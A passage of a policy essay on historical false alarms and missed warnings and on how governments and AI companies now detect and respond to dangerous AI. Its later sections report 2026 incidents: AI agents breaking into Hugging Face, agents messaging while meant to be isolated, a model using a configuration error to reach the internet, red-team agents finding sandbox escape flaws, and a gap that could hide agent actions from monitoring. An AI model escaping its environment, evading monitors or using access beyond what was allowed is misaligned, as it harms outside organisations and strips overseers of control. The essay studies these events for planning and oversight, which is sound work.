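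By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British government acted only after two of its inspectors studied 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66% of those who had done the job for 20 years or more. The rules it introduced in 1931 covered only parts of the manufacturing process and led to two prosecutions in the next 37 years. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, in 1960. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, and it took effect the following year.

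For asbestos, the delay from the first warning was 33 years to the first rules and 100 years to the ban. The ban came 34 years after 1964, when most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. For CFCs, another of the 14 cases, the American ban on most spray cans using them came four years after the first warning, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after it. These delays vary so much that a typical figure would mean little.

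Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which lengthened the delay. By the time researchers could measure the harm from one decade's dust, factories had become cleaner, and their owners could say that the new conditions were safe. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Many of the people who would die had already breathed in the dust by the time clear evidence arrived.

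A study for Greenpeace estimated that the Netherlands could have avoided about 34,000 of 52,600 expected victims by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. Greenpeace is not neutral, but British official figures also show around 3,000 deaths a year from asbestos cancers in the 1990s. Asbestos also saved some lives by preventing fires, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered. However, manufacturers had substitutes for most uses by the 1970s, so much of this benefit did not depend on asbestos.

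### How the agency chose its cases

For the 2001 report, the agency chose well-known hazards with enough evidence to judge how governments had responded. Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote about ozone, and Morris Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The editors took advice on topics for the 2013 report from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by Irving Selikoff, whose research helped establish the dangers of asbestos. Critics can therefore object that advocates of precaution picked the cases that supported their view.

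The agency is open about its authors' involvement and says it approached them because they knew the subjects well. It also invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution. The representatives pointed to an American publication with about 25 examples but, on closer examination, did not take up an offer to include the strongest half-dozen in the report.

This is a good reply to the charge that the agency ignored the other side, and few people would now dispute that asbestos and CFCs were dangerous. But it doesn't show how often governments miss warnings, because the editors selected cases in which governments had missed them.

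### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government overreacted, many of them from critics of regulation such as Aaron Wildavsky. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. For that evidence, they relied on international scientific panels where possible, then on national bodies and journal articles.

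Only four cases met both conditions. The table counts the verdicts in their full list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulatory action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Claim of overreaction ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
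| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

From 1977 the American government required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. American regulators were also slow to approve irradiation, which kills bacteria in food. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a destructive crop disease to return, but the disease did much less damage than the year before. The fourth case was a vaccination programme against swine flu.

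Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had used questionable criteria to call highly uncertain risks real. An article from Cambridge Network criticised the threshold for high confidence as subjective, and pointed out that the definition counts a campaign as a false alarm only if a regulator acts on it. These are serious objections. The list counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, for example, although food regulators generally consider it safe. False alarms can also do harm without any regulation. No government restricted the MMR vaccine over autism, but the scare still led some British parents not to vaccinate their children.

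Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published their criteria and verdicts so others could repeat the work. They are still confident that genuine false alarms are rare. They also suggest that some companies complain of overregulation to create doubt about real hazards. This may explain why critics' lists are so long, but each verdict still has to be based on the evidence about that risk.

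### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. In March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

The previous two flu pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If another pandemic would cost $3.9 billion and vaccination would prevent the entire loss, spending $135 million on vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. Lawsuits and other expenses eventually raised the bill to roughly $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 6%, or 12% if vaccination prevented only half the loss. Ford's advisers had good reason to think the chance was higher than that.

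One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. There was a sound objection to this conditional plan, because in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses reached patients before the massive outbreaks began. But according to some experts, the head of the Center for Disease Control discussed the idea only during a break, so the committee never properly considered it.

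Evidence soon emerged that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and an American study on monkeys also suggested the disease was mild. The programme continued, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease that was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated.

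Hansen and Tickner don't think the original decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. Making the vaccine was easy to defend, but giving it to millions of healthy people after the new results was harder to justify, especially as the virus had still not spread. The government could have set a date to review the evidence before the injections began.

### Why warnings fail when the information exists

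Lack of information explains only some missed warnings. In the preface to its first volume, the European Environment Agency called a lack of political will "an even more important factor" in these histories. Historians of surprise attacks offer another explanation, which also applies when officials badly want to prevent the harm.

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the RAND historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States. American intelligence had signals, information that correctly pointed to the danger, but also much noise, information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other reports suggested an attack on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win.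 The right signals are easy to pick out now that we know which target Japan chose. Secrecy and bureaucracy also kept the pieces of information in separate government agencies.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, blamed "a poverty of expectations" in a passage quoted by Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*. He said officials had concentrated on familiar dangers instead of likely ones. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes another of his explanations, that people cannot rise to the occasion until they are sure it has arrived, "which is usually too late". Yudkowsky made much the same argument about AI 55 years after the foreword.

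The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that better analysis would not end intelligence failures. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the paradox in Betts's work that failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always available before a major one. Collecting more information brings in more noise along with the signals. Reorganising the agencies doesn't solve the problem either. Pearl Harbor led to the modern American intelligence system, but new weaknesses seem to emerge after every reform, according to an essay on the website E-International Relations.

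Betts also pointed out that a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an enemy attacks on one day in 1,000. If a system detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet days, about one in 57 of its alarms will be real. If analysts make it more sensitive, it might detect 99% of attacks but give a false alarm on 20% of quiet days, and only about one alarm in 200 will be real. If officials then start to ignore half the alarms, their chance of responding to an attack falls from 90% to about 50%, even though the system detects more attacks.

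False alarms had lowered America's guard before Pearl Harbor. In the spring of 1973, Israel's military intelligence chief thought war with Egypt unlikely. Israel prepared for an attack anyway, and none came. Because he had been right, he was more credible when he gave the same advice that autumn, and Israel did not fully mobilise until the day Egypt and Syria attacked. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* lists this "cry-wolf syndrome" among the hazards of an analyst's work. Analysts can't avoid it simply by waiting for better evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as a choice between warning at once and waiting for more signals while the situation changes. The right choice depends on how likely an attack is, how quickly the crisis is developing and how the person receiving the warning weighs the possible errors.

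The comparison with technology has limits, because an enemy chooses when to attack and tries to deceive analysts, and a hazard such as asbestos does not. The comparison works better when the danger is another government's secret technology programme, where a false alarm can also start an arms race.

### Two mistaken races

American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942, German leaders decided against a full programme. Physicists had told them that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Weapons factories also needed the materials and workers. The United States committed itself fully that September, still believing that Germany was a rival.

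The American decision was still reasonable on the evidence available. The Allies knew that Germany had the scientists to attempt a bomb but knew little about its progress. Even a 10% chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb justified a very large effort to prevent it. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt a great mistake, but said the danger of a German bomb gave it some justification.

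This reason had largely disappeared by the end of 1944. In November an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were far behind. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, learned around this time that there was no German bomb programme and left. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. By then the government also wanted the bomb for use against Japan, but it should have had to justify that separately.

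Without the fear of a German bomb, nuclear weapons might have arrived years later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement to control them might have been easier. This is very speculative. Britain and the Soviet Union were already interested, and any country might have started a large programme after the war.

The second race began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union was moving ahead in missiles. The American air force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent retaliation. Ellsberg joined RAND at this time and believed he was helping to save the world. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties,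 turned down RAND's generous pension because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it.

In 1961, according to Ellsberg, a new intelligence estimate found only four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about 40. Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 not to build a large force of these early missiles, though Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned them out like sausages.

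There were better reasons for doubt in this case than in 1942, although the Soviet tests were real, Khrushchev's boasts were alarming, and the first Soviet atomic bomb had arrived sooner than many American officials expected. The large estimates mostly described what Soviet factories could produce, not missiles that anyone had seen, and army and navy intelligence disagreed with them. The air force had raised a similar alarm about bombers a few years earlier. The United States built its bomber fleet up to more than 2,500, while the Soviet Union produced only 93 of the bomber that had caused the most concern.

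The United States could reasonably protect its bombers by spreading them out and keeping some ready to take off, since this would deter an attack without threatening one. A large missile force was harder to justify because it could look like preparation for a first strike. The United States kept expanding its missile force even after the 1961 estimate, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. The American build-up was probably one cause of the crisis, although Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba.

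In both races, finding out what the rival was doing would have cost far less than the weapons. Secrecy also kept the corrected information from people who could have used it. Rotblat's colleagues did not hear his reasons, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret. These two cases don't show that most races are mistaken, because they were picked as examples of mistaken ones. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as General Groves did with the Soviet atomic bomb.

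### The warning about nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler warned about machines that did not yet exist. He expected engineers to build tiny assemblers that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If an assembler made one copy every 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. Assemblers that could feed on ordinary matter might spread faster than anyone could stop them and destroy all life, a danger Drexler called the "gray goo" problem.

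The arithmetic was correct, since 36 doublings give about 68.7 billion, but a runaway self-copying machine would also have to find energy and raw materials outdoors, process them and survive there. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible because their tools would be too large and sticky to place atoms precisely. Drexler rejected this, and they never settled the question.

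In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix revised the warning in *Safe exponential manufacturing*. They argued that molecular factories would not need machines that could live and reproduce on their own. A desktop factory that depended on specially supplied chemicals would be more efficient and could not replicate out of control. They still thought someone could in principle build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but they no longer thought ordinary development was likely to produce one by accident. That year Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would develop such self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. The two academies were more concerned about whether existing nanoparticles were toxic.

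Nobody has built such a machine in the 40 years since Drexler's book. The warning was therefore a false alarm about the near future, though this doesn't prove that the machines are impossible. It would not count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because governments did not restrict nanotechnology in response. Instead, the United States and other countries spent heavily on nanotechnology research. A full response in 1986 would have been expensive and useless, but a government could have agreed, at little expense, to review the danger if anyone built a machine that copied itself from simple chemicals.

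The warning about mirror life has a stronger basis than Drexler's warning about self-copying machines, because ordinary bacteria already show that a cell can find food, survive outdoors and copy itself. Drexler had no working example of a machine that could do the same.

### What false-alarm rate the evidence supports

None of this evidence gives a usable false-alarm rate for transformative technologies. Hansen and Tickner upheld four of 88 allegations of false alarm, or about 5%, but that is a share of the allegations, not of all warnings.

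Even within their list, the false-alarm rate is very uncertain. Sixty-four cases remain after excluding those with no regulatory action, the trade-offs and those where the critics ignored other risks. The rate among these is 6% if all 32 undecided risks are real and 56% if all 32 are harmless. It could be higher still if Cox is right that some of the "real" risks are doubtful. The list is also not a random sample of government decisions, since critics compiled much of it, and most of the cases concern chemicals, food and medicine.

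A proper estimate would have to start with a list of warnings made before anyone knew the outcome, then follow all of them. It would also need a way to recognise successful prevention. The European Environment Agency mentions the millennium bug as a possible false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting software that might misread dates after 1999, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. This could mean that they had fixed the problem or that it had never been very serious. Countries that had spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that at least some of the work was unnecessary. Researchers can make this kind of comparison only when some places face the same danger and do less about it.

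## How early warning and planning for advanced AI work now

The companies that build advanced AI also run many of the tests for danger, judge the results and choose most of the response. The warnings about asbestos and CFCs, by contrast, came from people who did not make them. Governments have started making their own plans for AI, but more slowly.

### What a capability threshold obliges a company to do

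OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also has Critical capability if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

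Under its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage or be stolen before release. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it hadn't decided what those safeguards would be, and it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

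On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

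OpenAI was following a conditional plan. It had named the sign in advance, and it changed its behaviour when the sign appeared. It also left a buffer by acting once it could no longer rule the capability out. But only about seven months separated the High and Critical ratings. Hospitals or power companies that needed a year to strengthen their defences against a Critical model would have had to start before OpenAI had rated any model High.

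OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Its framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. However, a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

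Safeguards that apply only at release don't cover the dangers of unreleased models. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, made this point in a letter to the treasury secretary on 5 August (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He wrote that people can rely on testing before sale for most products. But that summer, unreleased models from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' computers. He cited the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, which calls this gap the "undisclosed-models loophole" because the best models are usually known only to the companies' own staff.

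OpenAI's Critical level covers such models in principle, but only OpenAI applies it. Banks asked how a "FINRA for AI" might deal with these models. FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some leading models before release, and the developers don't pay its staff. However, it relies on companies for access and has no legal power to stop a release, so it is useful for detecting danger but depends on others to act on its findings.

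### The committee that Congress ordered

The American government's clearest order to plan for AGI is Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). It gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to establish an AI futures steering committee. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, chair the committee jointly. Its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the officials in charge of research, intelligence, purchasing and finance.

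The committee must consider AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or achieve AGI. It must analyse forecasts of how such systems could develop and what America's adversaries might do with them. It must also write a policy for evaluating and adopting these systems. Its strategy for using them must keep appropriate human judgement in decisions and consider how people could override the AI. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, including an unclassified part that the public can read. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

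Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that the act does not define AGI. The July 2025 Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, so Congress adopted a vaguer name but kept the undefined term. Leaving AGI undefined does little harm in a study, but it would be a serious fault in a conditional plan, because officials could agree on what to do when AGI arrives and then disagree about whether it has arrived.

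Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether the committee exists. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public material by 30 June showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether it had met. It adds that this isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. The committee's report isn't due until January, so its absence doesn't show the committee has failed.

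They have other reasons for doubt. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, whereas even the Uranium Committee of 1939, which achieved little, promised Szilárd some money at its first meeting. Depending on when it started, this committee may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members are very busy and may pass the work to subordinates with less authority, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later.

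Outside pressure may help. On 3 March, before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. In his letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the year before. He asked how well the United States could predict, before Chinese models were released, what they would do, and whether it could detect a secret data centre from its power supply, cooling or chip deliveries. He also asked whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one country a lasting lead.

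These are sensible questions to ask early. During the missile race of the late 1950s, the United States armed itself against a Soviet force that mostly didn't exist. Learning to count Chinese data centres would cost much less than another arms buildup based on a wrong estimate.

### A strategy is not yet a response plan

Section 1535 does not require operational planning. A committee could meet every duty in it without deciding who would call OpenAI if one of its models escaped, or who could order a data centre to shut down.

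In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Its staff would run wargames on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis, then write response plans for those scenarios. The plans would describe how the Pentagon would work with other officials, AI developers, and the companies that run large computing centres. The staff would also look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers and personnel that might stop it from carrying out the plans.

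Harrigan's amendment defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields, including cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement. The Pentagon would also have to divide AGI into tiers, which could serve as the signs that trigger steps in a conditional plan. Within a year of the amendment becoming law, the Pentagon would need a plan for incorporating the initiative's findings into existing military contingency plans. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need a graduate degree in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience.

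Parts of the proposal could increase the risks it was meant to address. It would have the Pentagon assess the value of a central, highly secure government project to develop AGI. Such a project might protect the technology from theft, but a rival could see it as the start of a race, much as American scientists saw the German uranium project.

The Pentagon can adopt AI quickly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before it introduced a platform called GenAI.mil, which up to 2 million now use each week. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly.

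Its timetable for checking the models is slower. Another section of the same defence act gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a common method for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems in use. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research. A very powerful system that a small team is testing could therefore be exempt from the required assessment.

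In a January memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and that the risk of moving too slowly was greater than the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its makers intend. This is a defensible view of a military competition, but it suggests that the officials who have to plan for dangerous AI will find it hard to recommend anything that slows adoption.

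### RAND's problems and exercises

RAND, which helped develop American nuclear strategy after 1945, has done some of the groundwork for such plans. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd described what a government would have to prepare for, but did not try to predict when AGI will arrive.

AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to respond. It might also shift power more gradually, towards whichever country makes the best use of it in its economy and armed forces. It might help people without expert knowledge make weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might act on their own in ways that nobody can control. The pursuit of AGI could also cause instability, even if nobody succeeds, because governments might fear that a rival is about to gain an unbeatable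 lead.

Mitre and Predd warn that progress on one problem can make another worse. A government that speeds up its own research to avoid being surprised by a decisive weapon may alarm its rivals and leave less time to make the systems controllable. The mistaken races for the atomic bomb and for missiles suggest this worry is realistic. Their list of problems covers what officials should consider but doesn't rank the problems for cases where two conflict.

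RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises test what officials might do in a crisis. RAND used "Day After" games in the 1990s to explore nuclear crises and attacks on computer networks. In the AGI version, players take the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. They learn about an unfolding crisis and must agree on what to recommend, often before they know what caused it.

In one exercise, players faced a scenario of widespread cyberattacks by AI systems that may be out of anyone's control. They found it hard to choose a response without knowing who was responsible. If a foreign government had launched the attacks, they might want to threaten it, but if no government controlled the AI, they might need that country's help. The exercise pointed to a need for experts who could quickly analyse an AI system's behaviour, infrastructure that could withstand attacks, and plans and lines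 of communication set up before a crisis.

An exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is, since its designers choose the scenario. But it can reveal what information people will need and how soon, as the Biggin Hill exercises did. A few games at a research institute provide much less practice than the RAF got from repeating its trials for months, particularly if the players leave government soon afterwards.

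### The European Union's legal trigger

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it. It then has to assess the model's risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

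The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, since a later model may be more capable despite using less. But a company knows how much it plans to use before training starts, so regulators can learn about a powerful model before anyone can test it. A capability threshold gives a more accurate warning, but only once the model can be tested.

The Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the law, sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The deadlines run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved, so they don't make it find out sooner. It is also less clear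 how far the law applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

These rules specify who must report to whom and by when, but they contain much less about what the Commission would do the day after it received a report of a serious attack.

### How long detection and disclosure took

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how the chain works under pressure. In July, during an OpenAI test of their hacking abilities, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The table gives the main dates, mostly from OpenAI's own accounts.

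| | Hugging Face breach | September escape |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 20 September |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | 20 September |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | By 25 September, by OpenAI |
| Pause in training | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | 11 days, from 20 September |

In July, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack first and made it public four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. During those four days, anyone deciding how to respond faced the question that had troubled RAND's players, although the damage was far smaller. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an independent account on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined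 the attack.

OpenAI reacted faster in September than in July, though two incidents aren't enough to show a trend. This may be because it had improved its monitoring, but the September model was also in a training run that staff could stop, while the July agents had reached another company's systems.

Other cases took longer to become known. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests with faulty settings. The earliest of these tests took place in April, about three months or more before the disclosure. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and The Straits Times reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Somebody noticed the two incidents in the table fairly soon, so they probably make detection look better than it is.

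A company can also end a pause weeks before announcing it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce it until 23 October. For those three weeks, a government that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the company's most advanced training was still on hold.

### OpenAI's pauses

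The pauses did stop work, and they must have been expensive. The one OpenAI announced in August stopped some of the final training that prepares its latest models for release, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training, evaluation and use with outside tools for its most capable models. That month it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests.

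During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring before it restarted training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected.

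The exercise also helped people outside the company by exposing a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but neither they nor anyone else independent of OpenAI has confirmed this.

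OpenAI paused each time after agents had already broken through a barrier, not in response to a warning sign it had agreed on with others in advance. It decided by itself what to fix and when to restart. It did respond seriously and made some sacrifices to do so. But the warning sign in July was a break-in at another company, and for a more dangerous capability, a warning at that stage would come too late.

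### Anthropic's pledge and the argument about rivals

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety goals and regular reports on risk.

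Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be no safer. The argument has some force, because a company that falls far behind can't study the most capable systems or show others how to make them safer. But the new exception, like the one Karnofsky described, removes the promise in a close race, when the promise matters most.

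Anthropic has still held some work back. In August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But whether to hold work back is now more clearly Anthropic's own choice, so other people can't plan around it.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in an essay, quoted by MeriTalk, that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His call is consistent with dropping the pledge if one believes a pause is worthwhile only when rivals join. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place.

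American officials apply Anthropic's argument about rivals to countries. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that day that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, later said that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing. If they are right, a country that paused would give up an advantage without removing the danger.

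In his August letter, Banks usefully suggested asking whether a policy would be worth adopting even if China did nothing. If it would, the United States can ask China to adopt it too and be no worse off if China cheats. A long pause on training might fail that test, since it would give China time to catch up. Finding out quickly when a company's AI agents have broken into another company's computers seems to pass it easily. Competition with rivals is therefore a much weaker argument against monitoring, testing and reporting than against a general slowdown.

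### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. It followed weeks of argument over AI safety, in which some of the companies asked for federal regulation. The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal tests, checks by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

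President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, but the accord appears to have no legal force. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The announcement set no timetable and did not specify the task force's powers, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Nothing published at that point gave it a role in enforcing the accord. By mid-October it had adopted a charter (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

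The administration defends this approach by arguing that new restrictions could hold American companies back and that existing law already covers harmful products. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said that the administration had resisted meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* also reports his complaint that nobody knew whether Clayton's role would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

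Kupor, the task force's vice-chair, partly answered him on 12 October. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he says the government will not just "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". Independent auditors might report to company boards, and officials would keep the power to check compliance and take enforcement action. This would be a substantial improvement on the accord, but in mid-October the task force was still considering it.

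Liability law is also a poor substitute for a plan. It gives companies a reason to be careful, because they may have to pay for harm they cause. But it doesn't establish what to do during an attack, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns.

### Which parts are working plans

OpenAI's safeguards for High models come closest to a working plan. The framework specifies the warning sign, and the company has the staff and equipment to respond and has already used the plan. Its arrangements for Critical models are less settled. OpenAI tightened its controls in August, after it began to suspect that Astra was Critical, so it was still preparing part of its response when the warning sign appeared. The European rules are a working plan for getting information to a regulator, but not for handling an emergency.

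Section 1535 requires a committee to think about a plan, which is useful if its members take the work seriously. The White House accord is less specific, since the companies promised several kinds of checks but left the standards for later meetings. The task force has leaders and a charter, but until it decides how to verify the companies' claims, it adds little to what they already do voluntarily.

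The weakest point is the step between a company discovering a problem and a government acting on it. In September, OpenAI could stop its own training within a day because its staff had the authority to do so. If its agents had been attacking a power grid from computers that OpenAI didn't control, other people would have had to act, and none of these American arrangements specifies who. Harrigan's response plans would have dealt with that problem. They would need a few dozen qualified people and regular practice, which is far less effort than the Pentagon has put into getting 2 million people to use AI.

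## What history can and cannot say about forecasting advanced AI

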